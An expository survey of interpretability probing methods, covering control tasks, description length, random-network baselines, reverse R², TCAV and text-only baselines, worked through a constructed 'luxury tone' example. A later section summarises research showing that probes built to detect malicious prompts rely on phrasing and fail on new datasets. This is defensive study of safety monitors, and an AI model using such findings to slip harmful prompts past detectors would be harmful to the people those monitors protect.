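*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it must always be one or the other, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. More seriously, control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe, since a probe can memorise labels for words only if the layer encodes which word is present. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real labels. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of the methods compared, although the method came out as the most selective in the paper's other tests. So low selectivity doesn't by itself prove that a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning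 rather than from the layer.

### Description length

Memorising random labels usually takes more data or a larger probe than learning a real pattern. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. Apart from the units, this is what each passage adds to the sum in the logistic probe's training objective. Bob also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to send it.

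One way to include that cost is to let Bob train the probe himself as the labels arrive, which Voita and Titov call online coding. With the nine training categories of the luxury set, it could go like this (constructed numbers):

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Average cost per label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 | nothing | 1 bit | 40 bits |
| Next 40 | 40 passages | 0.7 bits | 28 bits |
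| Next 80 | 80 passages | 0.5 bits | 40 bits |
| Last 200 | 160 passages | 0.3 bits | 60 bits |

The total is 168 bits, compared with 360 for sending the labels without a probe. If the labels followed no pattern, training would not help and the total would be at least about 360. If a probe can learn the tone from one layer after 40 passages but needs 300 for another, the first layer gets a much shorter code, even if both probes eventually reach 91% accuracy.

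On ELMo's embedding layer, description length correctly favoured real part-of-speech labels over Hewitt and Liang's random labels, even where accuracy favoured the random ones. A neural-network probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random labels took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones 163, by a method that explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

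Description length also separates layers whose accuracies are almost equal. ELMo's first and second layers reached 97.5% and 97.3%, and which scored higher depended on the random seed. Their description lengths, 85 and 103 kilobits, differed clearly and were stable across seeds. This is useful for luxury tone, where the numbers of test passages classified correctly at layers 12, 20 and 28 are within two of each other.

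### Networks that nobody has trained

Another control keeps the labels but uses an untrained model. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes on an LSTM with random weights. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word. When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on parts of speech, and within 8 on a harder task with more than 1,000 grammatical categories.

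The gap widened when the probes had less data. With 1% of the labelled sentences, part-of-speech accuracy was about 95% for the best trained model and 75% for the untrained network, which was below the 82% achieved by guessing each word's most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that with plenty of data the probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. They tested this by training probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. Apparently, random layers preserve the words quite well, and training replaces some of that detail with grammar.

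Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings but put random matrices in the layers above them. In one task, probes classified the relation between two phrases, such as an instrument and its user. They reached 55.8% accuracy on the embeddings alone, 69.1% on the first random layer, and 75.2% on the first trained layer. So mixing in the context at random accounted for about two-thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the embeddings.

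The luxury team could run the same test. Even in an untrained model with the same architecture, words such as "timepiece" affect the last token's activation. Suppose the untrained model's probe labels 96 of the 120 test passages correctly and the base model's probe labels 109. Reporting only the 109 would be misleading, since the architecture and the words account for most of the improvement over chance. A later section discusses whether the remaining difference reflects tone or particular words.

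### Why rich features make linear readout cheap

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) generalizes this observation about untrained networks. It proves that a linear probe can recover almost any reasonably smooth property of the input from enough random features. A random feature is a fixed function of the input with randomly chosen parameters, such as a neuron with random weights.

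The proof is short. Let z(x) be the property, for example how luxurious the passage x is. If the random features are rich enough to express z, one can write it as a weighted average over all the features that could have been drawn:

z(x) = E[β(ω) · ψ_ω(x)]

Here ω stands for a feature's random parameters, ψ_ω(x) for its value and β(ω) for its weight. A real network has only d features, but these are a random sample from all possible ones, so their weighted average approximates the full average in much the same way that an opinion poll approximates an election result. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value a feature can take and R measures how complicated z is. It follows that for a single property the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

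d ≥ K²R² / (εδ)

With K = R = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, 400 features are enough. With R = 10, the formula gives 40,000. Nobody knows R for luxury tone, so the theorem doesn't show that 4,096 random features would be enough. It also guarantees only that good probe weights exist, and finding them from 360 labelled passages may be much harder.

Still, the theorem means that two very different networks can both produce a highly accurate probe. In one, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the property and a few others like it account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, a "kernel machine", the activations are a huge collection of features, and the property is one of the many things a weighted sum can extract.

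They propose three tests to tell these apart. The first is reverse predictivity. An ordinary probe predicts the property from the activations, and its forward R² is the share of the property's variance that it explains. Reverse R² goes the other way. It is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the property explains:

reverse R² = variance due to the property / (variance due to the property + all other variance)

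If one of 4,096 coordinates equals the property exactly, and the others vary just as much but are unrelated to it, forward R² is 1 and reverse R² is 1/4,096, or about 0.02%.

Their second test, spectral concentration, measures whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the properties. Their third test is to train the probe under one condition and evaluate it under another, such as a different visual style.

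#### The simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on small networks where they knew the right answer. Each input started as a random point in a square, and the two properties to recover were its coordinates. A fixed layer turned the point into 256 random cosine waves, and a network with 1,024 output features processed the result. Some networks kept their random weights. Others learned to output the original point through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

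| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Reverse R² can distinguish these networks, but a probe can't. The effect of weight decay makes sense, because reading a property from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights, and penalising those weights favours giving the property more variance. The other two tests were less decisive at this size. A probe trained on the random network using points near the middle of the square also did fairly well on points near the edge.

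#### Pretrained vision models

They then tested image models on computer-generated scenes with people and animals in known positions. For DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, the forward R² for the positions was 0.88. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 when the researchers tuned the probe's penalty. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one.

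The value of 0.18 is low partly because twelve positions can explain at most as much variance as the twelve strongest directions in the activations. In one of the two visual styles, the positions explained 35% of this maximum in the trained model and 5% in the random one. Probes also transferred partly from one visual style to the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network.

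The random network fell well short of the trained one on forward R², which counts against the strongest sceptical reading, that the richness of the features fully explains probe accuracy. The theorem describes what happens as the number of features grows without limit, but at DINOv3's 768 dimensions training still made a large difference.

### What reverse R² would mean for luxury tone

Reverse R² tests whether a set of properties dominates a layer, which is a much stronger condition than the layer encoding them. A single tone could not pass this test in a language model, because the activations must also reflect the topic, the grammar, the likely next word and much else.

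For a yes-or-no concept with equal numbers of examples on each side, reverse R² is a quarter of the squared distance between the two group means, divided by the total variance. In a made-up example, suppose the luxury and plain means at layer 20 are 4 units apart and the total variance is 400. Reverse R² is then 4/400, or 1%. If the scores along the direction between the means are roughly normal within each group, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a boundary halfway between the means labels about 91% of the passages correctly. So a probe can be as accurate as the one in the luxury example even when reverse R² is only 1%.

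The linear representation hypothesis predicts low reverse R² values. If an activation is the sum of 100 independent, equally strong features in perpendicular directions, each explains 1% of the variance. A low reverse R² is therefore not evidence against the claim that luxury tone is one direction among many. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that low scores rule out only a linear world model of the chosen properties, and that the test undervalues features on low-variance directions. In their results, the larger DINOv3 models had a higher forward R² than the smaller ones but a lower reverse R².

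A probe's accuracy can also depend on the coordinates used to express a model's activations. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that, under standard technical conditions, if two language models always produce the same output scores, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. This difference doesn't affect an unpenalised linear probe, because its weights can be adjusted to give exactly the same probe scores. Lee and Kondor argue that probes should have this property, and show that among suitably simple families of probes, only polynomials of limited degree have it. Linear probes are the simplest useful case.

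Reverse R² can change even when the model's outputs don't. If a final layer has two unrelated coordinates of variance 1, one of which is the tone, reverse R² is 0.5. Multiplying the tone coordinate by 10 and dividing the output weights applied to it by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged but raises reverse R² to 100/101, or about 0.99. Lee and Kondor's theorem covers only the final layer, and a trained model has one particular scale, so reverse R² still describes something real about it. But it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of how much information about tone the model encodes.

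### What held-out tests and controls leave open

Testing on unseen product categories addresses the problem of dimension, and control tasks and description length address memorisation reasonably well. None of these methods resolves the argument from random features. In the simulation, the probes on random networks were accurate on points they had never seen. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe on an untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6, not far below the 26.0 for ELMo's first layer. Layers with random weights would therefore count as encoding parts of speech by the standard in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research that treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property.

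Someone who holds the encoding view could accept that an untrained network with enough features may linearly represent luxury tone, since the definition from Lee and colleagues doesn't mention training. This is consistent, but it makes "layer 20 encodes luxury tone" a less interesting claim than most people would assume, because they usually want to know what the model has learned.

The gap in probe accuracy between the trained model and an untrained copy, with the same architecture, probe and passages, is a useful measure of what training added. The gap was large for DINOv3, and small for part-of-speech probes on ELMo when the probes had plenty of data. Even a large gap would not show whether the model uses the luxury tone when it writes.

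## The case that the output must respond to the concept

On the third view of probes, luxury tone matters at layer 20 only if moving the activation towards luxury would change the model's output. The second part of TCAV tests this.

### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

Split the network at layer 20. The first part turns a passage x into an activation a. The second part, h, turns a into a number, such as an image classifier's raw score for "zebra". Let v be the concept activation vector (CAV), scaled to length 1. Now move the activation a tiny distance ε along v and divide the change in the output by ε:

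S(x) = lim (h(a + εv) − h(a)) / ε = ∇h(a) · v, as ε goes to 0

The gradient ∇h(a) contains the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of the activation. The step changes coordinate i by εvᵢ, which changes the output by about εvᵢ times the i-th entry of the gradient. Adding up these changes and dividing by ε gives the dot product S = ∇h(a)·v, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity.

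Take the constructed difference-of-means direction from earlier, (2, 1). Its length is √5, so v is about (0.89, 0.45). If the gradient for one passage is (0.4, −0.1), then

S = 0.4 × 0.89 − 0.1 × 0.45 ≈ 0.31

A step of length 0.1 towards luxury would raise the output by about 0.031.

The direction v depends on the labelled activations and the gradient depends on the later layers, so the two can be unrelated. With a gradient of (−0.1, 0.2), S would be 0, and the output would not respond to a small step towards luxury even if the probe labelled every passage correctly.

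The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which S is positive. In the original method, these are all the inputs of one class, such as photographs of zebras. If S is positive for 48 of 60 inputs, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect. A score near 0 usually means that the concept lowers the output, but the score would also be 0 if S were exactly 0 for every input. The size of S doesn't affect the score, so a value of 0.001 counts as much as 5. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take size into account.

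### Is the score different from chance?

Even a random set of examples produces a CAV, and a random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to the gradient. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random negative examples each time. If the concept is meaningful, the scores should be consistently above or below 0.5. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. With their two hypotheses, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

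At one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, some CAVs for dots gave misleadingly high scores for zebras, but they failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes always ranked first.

Even so, the test is probably too lenient. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean has a standard error of 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 would count as highly significant. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) tried the test on pairs chosen because they seemed unrelated, such as texture and great white sharks, and found a significant effect at every layer examined.

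Pfau and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. It repeatedly shuffles the concept labels and trains a CAV on the shuffled data to see how extreme the scores become by chance. Combined with a different measure of sensitivity, discussed below, the test produced no false positives after correction for multiple tests. With TCAV's own measure, and before that correction, it only reduced the false positive rate for sharks from 100% to 60%. Nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it classifies sharks, so some of these may be true positives.

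Random negatives also make it hard to distinguish similar concepts. For example, the CAVs for brown hair and black hair tend to point in similar directions. A relative CAV, such as the luxury probe's, avoids this problem but has no random negatives to redraw, so the team can use a permutation test instead. They can randomly swap the "luxury" and "plain" labels within each product's pair and retrain the CAV, repeat this several hundred times, and compare the real score with the resulting scores.

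### Tests on image classifiers

Many of the 2018 results were expected, such as red mattering for fire engines and huskies for dogsleds. Others revealed biases, including the importance of the concept "female" for the class "apron".

These examples can't show that the scores are correct, because nobody knows exactly what the networks used. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case in which the right answer was approximately known. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each. In one version of the data the caption always named the object, and in others random words replaced some or all of the captions. They trained a separate network on each of four versions. Each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both, so they tested it on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly.

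They then trained one CAV for the picture and one for the caption, and the scores closely matched the results of this test. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture however reliable the captions were, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the picture's score. This is good evidence, but it comes from three classes and two very different concepts.

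Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. The participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study did not ask people to interpret TCAV scores, so it does not directly compare the two methods.

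A network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use to diagnose that level and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe level. This fitted the network's known tendency to grade level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. A probe's accuracy could have shown that the network detects the aneurysms, but not that they affect its grades.

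### TCAV for text

Text classifiers have classes too, so TCAV applies to them with few changes. A tutorial for Captum, a software library for interpreting neural networks, uses it on a small classifier of film reviews, with "positive adjectives" as the concept. The concept examples are seven tokens long, with words such as "good" or "fantastic" in varying positions among uninformative filler. The negatives are five sets of random lines from poems. Training a separate classifier to distinguish the concept examples from each set gives five CAVs per layer.

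The tutorial then computes TCAV scores for three positive sentences, such as "It was a fantastic play", and three negative ones. Positive adjectives scored high for the positive sentences and low for the negative ones. The low scores are slightly odd, because the network has a single output for sentiment and one might expect a step towards positive adjectives to push it the same way in both groups. But with three sentences in each group, each score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the tutorial is better as a guide to the procedure than as evidence.

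Its significance test compares the scores for adjectives with the scores for the neutral text, instead of with 0.5. If both directions come from the same boundary, this makes less difference than it seems to, because the directions are exactly opposite and the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are 0.

#### Choosing an output

A language model that writes product copy has no "luxury" class, so the team has to define an output. One natural choice is

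F(x) = log p(luxury continuation | x) − log p(plain continuation | x)

For a passage about a watch, the luxury continuation might be "A sapphire crystal guards the dial" and the plain one "The dial has a sapphire cover". The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the two sentences should be similar in length. If their log-probabilities are −22 and −19, F is −3 and the plain sentence is about 20 times as likely under the model. A positive S means a small step towards luxury would narrow this gap. Subtracting the plain sentence's log-probability also removes effects unrelated to tone. For example, a step that made any sentence about the dial more likely would raise both terms.

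Because F is a number rather than a class, the team could also average S over inputs without reducing each value to its sign. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) does this for models that grade spoken language tests, averaging the cosine between the concept direction and the gradient of the predicted grade. The aim is to distinguish attributes that a model merely represents, such as a speaker's gender, from those that affect the grade. In the worked example above, this cosine is 0.76.

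Plain passages are probably the most informative, because the model may already assign a high probability to a luxury continuation after luxury copy.

#### Choosing token positions

The luxury probe uses the activation at the full stop that ends each passage, so it is simplest to take the gradient there. That activation directly affects the prediction of the next word. It also affects the rest of the continuation, because later tokens can attend to it in the blocks after layer 20.

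Another option is to add up the sensitivities at all the passage's tokens, which corresponds to moving every activation by the same small step. That would suit a CAV trained on averaged activations better than one trained at full stops, whose direction may mean something different at the word "leather".

Shafran and Geva (2026) show in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* how much the token position can matter. They gave a language model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and computed how a small step along a direction for "green" would change the probability of "green" as the next word. The output was over three times as sensitive to changes at the last token as at earlier ones. But the step had 3.2 times more effect on the probability of "green" at the word "green", seven tokens before the end, than at the last token, because the change it caused in the output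 was more relevant to "green".

Their general analysis explains why a concept may have little effect even if a probe finds it easily. They define the output as the total probability of a set of words associated with the concept. If a small step changes the model's raw scores for all words by Δz, that probability changes by the covariance between Δz and an indicator that is 1 for concept words and 0 for others, with each word weighted by its current probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, which gives three factors:

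- **Capacity** is the standard deviation of Δz, or how much the step changes the output at all.
- **Responsiveness** is the standard deviation of the indicator. It is low if the concept words are nearly impossible or nearly certain in the context.
- **Alignment** is the correlation, or whether the step favours the concept words over the others.

Shafran and Geva tested these factors with 50 concepts in four language models. Low capacity reduced the effect of a step by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, a step towards the concept could make its words less likely.

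The log-probability difference F can rise even when the model's output barely changes. If a step raises a luxury sentence's probability from one in a million to three in a million and leaves the plain sentence's probability unchanged, F rises by 1.1, but the model will still almost never write the luxury sentence. A team that cares about what the model writes should report the probabilities as well as F.

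These results also imply that, for the same concept and layer, S can be positive for some passages and negative for others. A TCAV score of 0.6 may therefore reflect a real effect that depends on context, rather than a weak or noisy one.

### Why the score is 0 or 1 near the output

Near the end of a network, the TCAV score loses most of its information. Suppose that only a linear step remains between the activation and the output:

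h(a) = w·a + b

The gradient is then w for every input, so S is always w·v. The score is 1 if w·v is positive and 0 otherwise, so testing sixty passages gives no more information than testing one.

A typical language model ends with a normalisation and then a linear map that gives each word a raw score z. A word's log-probability is its z minus a term that is the same for all words. If both continuations are single words, this term cancels in F, leaving the difference between two raw scores, which is linear in the normalised activation. The problem doesn't arise at layer 20 of 32, because 12 more blocks follow and the gradient varies between passages.

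A score of 1 at such a layer may depend on the choice of classifier, so it can be weaker evidence than it appears. If w is (0.3, −0.4), its dot product with the difference-of-means direction (2, 1) is 0.2, so the score is 1. The support vector machine's direction from the same constructed data is (1, 1), which gives a dot product of −0.1 and a score of 0.

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves this result and uses it to save time. At the last layer before a linear output, one dot product replaces computing a gradient for every input. The paper proposes using this layer's TCAV score to approximate the scores of the few layers before it. It measures agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their TCAV scores. Across 28 concepts and four networks, agreement with the last layer was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before it.

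They also argue that much of the variation in TCAV scores comes from the support vector machine, which depends heavily on the few examples closest to the boundary. They replace it with a method that, for yes-or-no labels, gives the difference of means. One test used photographs of faces in which 99.35% of blond people wore no necktie, so a network that detects blond hair could learn to treat a necktie as evidence against blond hair. With the difference of means, the necktie's score for "not blond" was 1.000 at every layer they tested in three networks. With the support vector machine, the score fell to 0.45 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 0.34 between runs.

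Their text experiment used RoBERTa, a language model they trained to detect toxic comments. Difference-of-means scores at layers 7 to 11 agreed perfectly with the score at the final layer, while agreement for the support vector machine was between 0.44 and 0.70.

These results favour the difference of means, but perfect agreement doesn't prove that the scores are accurate. The stand-in's score for a single CAV can only be 0 or 1, so other layers agree with it perfectly only if their scores are equally extreme. Such scores can't show which of two concepts matters more. One exception to the results was a network trained on faces, where agreement was only 0.2 at the layer immediately before the stand-in. Another was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the support vector machine often gave better agreement. Aslam and colleagues recommend the support vector machine for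 such complex problems.

The stand-in is too far away to be reliable for a luxury probe at layer 20, so it is safer to compute the score at several layers. Pfau and colleagues did this for seven concepts, and the effect had the same direction across layers for six of them.

### Why more data may not stabilise the score

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same analysis can give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. The CAV becomes more stable as the number of random examples grows, but in most of their experiments, including tests on text, the score's variance stopped falling. This happens because the score counts the inputs for which S is positive. If S is close to zero for many inputs, a tiny change in the CAV can switch them from positive to negative. They recommend splitting the random examples into several modest batches,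 training a CAV on each, and averaging the scores.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, keep all the data together and replace the sign count. In one version of their method, each input contributes Φ(S/τ) instead of 0 or 1. Here τ is the standard deviation of S that results from uncertainty about the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Under their assumptions, Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With τ = 0.2, four constructed passages would count as follows:

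| Passage | S | Standard TCAV | α-TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 1 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | 0.54 |
| C | −0.02 | 0 | 0.46 |
| D | −0.30 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Score | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If retraining the CAV changes S for passage B from 0.02 to −0.01, the standard score falls from 0.50 to 0.25, but the α-TCAV score falls only to 0.49.

Schnoor and colleagues also point out that splitting the data makes each CAV noisier and moves the average score towards 0.5. Suppose S for some input is two standard deviations above zero when the CAV uses all the data. The expected standard score for that input is then 0.98. With five batches, S is only 0.9 standard deviations above zero in each, and the expected score falls to 0.81. A second setting of α-TCAV reproduces this batch average from a single CAV, and in theory its variance is no larger.

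In tests with ten attributes and ten bird classes, this second setting had the lowest variance of the four methods compared, and it ranked concepts almost exactly as averaging did. The two papers' recommendations are compatible, since averaging over batches makes sense for a team that keeps the standard sign count, while α-TCAV makes better use of a small data set. Neither method can correct a CAV that points to something other than the intended concept. In the bird data, results depended on whether the reference direction gave every species equal weight, because some attributes are much more common in some species than in others.

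### Small steps and larger ones

A gradient gives the output's rate of change as the step shrinks to zero. If later layers respond to luxury tone only above some threshold, S could be 0 even though a larger step would change the output a lot.

Pfau and colleagues therefore take a step of fixed length and measure the actual change in the predicted probability. To compare this with TCAV, they trained a network on images of lymph nodes in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so that the network could use contrast as a shortcut. They altered each image's contrast by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation with this true effect was 0.85 for their method and −0.09 for TCAV.

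The second figure overstates TCAV's weakness, because it comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. At three other layers, TCAV ranked 68% to 70% of image pairs correctly, compared with 83% to 91% for the finite step. Step length probably doesn't explain most of the difference. At the layer where TCAV ranked only 45% of pairs correctly, a step 100 times shorter than the usual one still ranked 81% correctly. Between those two lengths, the average change in probability was almost exactly proportional to the step. Much of the improvement may therefore come from measuring the change in probability rather than the cosine between the CAV and the gradient, as TCAV did.

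Shafran and Geva's results suggest that local calculations can work over a fairly wide range of step sizes in language models. The researchers used derivatives to predict how much steps of length 0.3 to 128 would change the distribution over next words, and the predictions closely matched the actual changes. But the steps were in random directions, and the test measured the total size of the change, not whether it favoured a particular concept.

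The luxury team can check its own case with only two runs of the model per passage, one normal and one with a finite step along the CAV at layer 20. It can then compare the change in F with S times the length of the step.

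## Does the probe read the tone, or the words and topics that come with it?

The three views disagree first about a probe that succeeds for the wrong reason. Suppose the luxury probe gets its 91% mostly by detecting words such as "exquisite". On the encoding view, layer 20 still linearly represents the labels, at least for passages like these. Sceptics would say that anyone can see "exquisite" in the text, so the probe has revealed nothing about the model. On the third view, the team would be testing whether the output responds to words like "exquisite", even if the team calls the direction "luxury tone".

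### Matched pairs and held-out categories

Luxury copy differs from ordinary copy in more than tone. It describes watches more often than buckets, mentions higher prices and particular brands, and tends to be more formal. Its sentences may also differ in length. A probe trained on a company's existing copy could use any of these differences instead of tone.

The matched pairs in the constructed data rule out shortcuts based on product type, brand or price, but not ones based on features that the copywriter changes along with the tone. For example, in the pair of watch descriptions in the first section, the plain one has "40 mm" and "50 metres" in digits, while the luxury one spells both numbers out. If the copywriter did this throughout, a classifier that only checked for digits could score close to 100%.

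Testing on unseen product categories wouldn't expose this shortcut, because descriptions of sofas contain numbers too. Such a test only rules out cues tied to particular products. The probe could still rely on any cue that works across products, including the word "exquisite", formality and the copywriter's personal habits.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which evaluates detectors of malicious prompts, makes a similar criticism of an earlier detector. That detector's developers held out whole types of attack but took the training and test prompts from the same datasets. In the paper's own tests, which held out entire datasets, probes on raw activations still reached an AUC of 0.912. For luxury tone, the equivalent would be to test the probe on passages by a different copywriter, preferably at another company.

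Formality needs a separate check because the luxury passage in a pair is nearly always the more formal one. The team could add passages that are formal but not luxurious, such as "The purchaser is advised that the strap is unsuitable for immersion." If the probe labels many of these as luxury, it is partly detecting formality.

### Comparing the probe with word counts

A text-only baseline shows how well a classifier can do from vocabulary alone. The most common kind uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which counts each word in a passage and gives rare words more weight. In its simplest form,

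weight = count × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of training passages and n is the number that contain the word. If "exquisite" occurs in 18 of the 360 training passages, each occurrence has a weight of ln 20, or about 3.0. If "the" occurs in 350 of them, its weight is only 0.03. A logistic regression then learns from these weights as the probe learns from activations, with the same training and test passages.

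Suppose this baseline labels 98 of the 120 test passages correctly and the probe labels 109 correctly (constructed numbers). The probe's 91% accuracy looks less impressive next to the 82% from word counts alone. To judge the difference, the team should look at the passages that only one of the two labels correctly. If the probe alone is right on 17 and the baseline alone on 6, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time between equally good classifiers. The activations then probably carry information that the word counts miss. But word counts ignore word order, so that information could be as simple as a common two-word phrase. Adding word pairs and short character sequences to the baseline makes the comparison fairer.

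Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) combined most of these safeguards in *Structured but Silent*. They tested whether a language model's activations show what a request will require: outside information, further processing such as a calculation, or an action such as a booking. Each request had a yes-or-no label for each of the three. Half of the 1,600 training requests came from families of eight that shared a scenario and included every combination of labels once. No family appeared in both the training and test data, and five of the families' subject areas appeared only in the test data.

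Probes on four models got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests. Three text-only baselines reached 83.3% to 86.0%, so even with this careful design, the wording alone was often enough to predict the labels.

Choo and colleagues then used 220 requests with deliberately misleading words. One is a question about how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the request already includes the number. On these requests the probes fell to between 58% and 62%, and the baselines to between 36% and 39%. The probes had therefore relied partly on wording, but the activations also contained information that the baselines couldn't use. The probes outperformed not only word counts but also a baseline that used sentence embeddings from a separate neural network. The main weakness of this test is that language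 models wrote and screened the requests.

How much the activations add beyond word frequencies depends on the concept. In experiments by Lee and Kondor with 500 labelled examples, sentiment probes on two language models had AUCs of 0.958 and 0.975, compared with 0.710 for TF-IDF. For toxicity the gap was much smaller, with AUCs of 0.896 and 0.912 against 0.836, perhaps because toxic text has a more distinctive vocabulary.

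*Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) gives some reason to expect a gap for style too. The study looked for the main ways 30 responses to a prompt varied. With text embeddings, it found mostly differences in length and vocabulary. Precision against the styles that human annotators had requested was 38.4% with text embeddings and 72.8% with a language model's activations.

### Probes for malicious prompts

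When two classes come from different sources, counts of words and short phrases can be enough to tell them apart. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones, taking each class from its own public dataset. The probes correctly labelled over 98% of held-out prompts from the same datasets, but classifiers that used only those counts scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%.

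On two new collections of malicious prompts, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%. Wang and colleagues ran three further tests to find out what the probes had learned:

- They replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious.
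- They then reworded the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing of the malicious datasets. The probes now labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly.
- They tried harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes labelled 40% to 80% of these as malicious.

So the probes relied heavily on phrasing and on particular words. The near-zero accuracies are harder to interpret, because each new collection contained only malicious prompts. If the scores of all new prompts had shifted towards the harmless side, accuracy could fall to zero even if the probe still ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones. An AUC computed on new prompts of both kinds would show whether the probe still ranked them correctly.

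These results do not mean that the models failed to represent harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The training data probably caused the probes' failure. Nearly any difference between the two datasets would have separated the classes, so nothing in the training favoured harm over phrasing. A luxury probe trained on one company's adverts and another company's parts catalogue would have the same problem.

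Wang and colleagues tested the word-count classifiers only on the original datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes both methods as failing on new data. It also reports that probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on one test set and by 0.03 to 0.20 on another.

### A probe on the embeddings

Word counts represent "exquisite" and "sumptuous" as unrelated features, but their embeddings are probably similar. A probe on the embeddings, often called layer 0, can therefore generalise from one word to the other before the first block runs.

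In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) first trained a probe on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to distinguish positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates. The training set had 144 prompts, and the test set had 48 prompts with adjectives that did not appear in training. The probe scored 100% on the embeddings and between about 96% and 100% in all later layers. Someone who looked only at a middle layer might have concluded that the model's blocks had computed the sentiment, when it was already readable from the individual words.

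Leung then made the label depend on a combination of words. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. No classifier that adds up a score for each word can get all four right. Suppose "wonderful" scores p, "terrible" q and "not" n. Scoring "wonderful" above "terrible" requires p > q, but scoring "not terrible" above "not wonderful" requires q + n > p + n, and therefore q > p.

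The probe on the embeddings scored exactly 50%, as expected. Accuracy rose to 59% after the first block and reached 100% by layer 8. This rise is much better evidence that the model computed something, although it comes from one model and simple templates.

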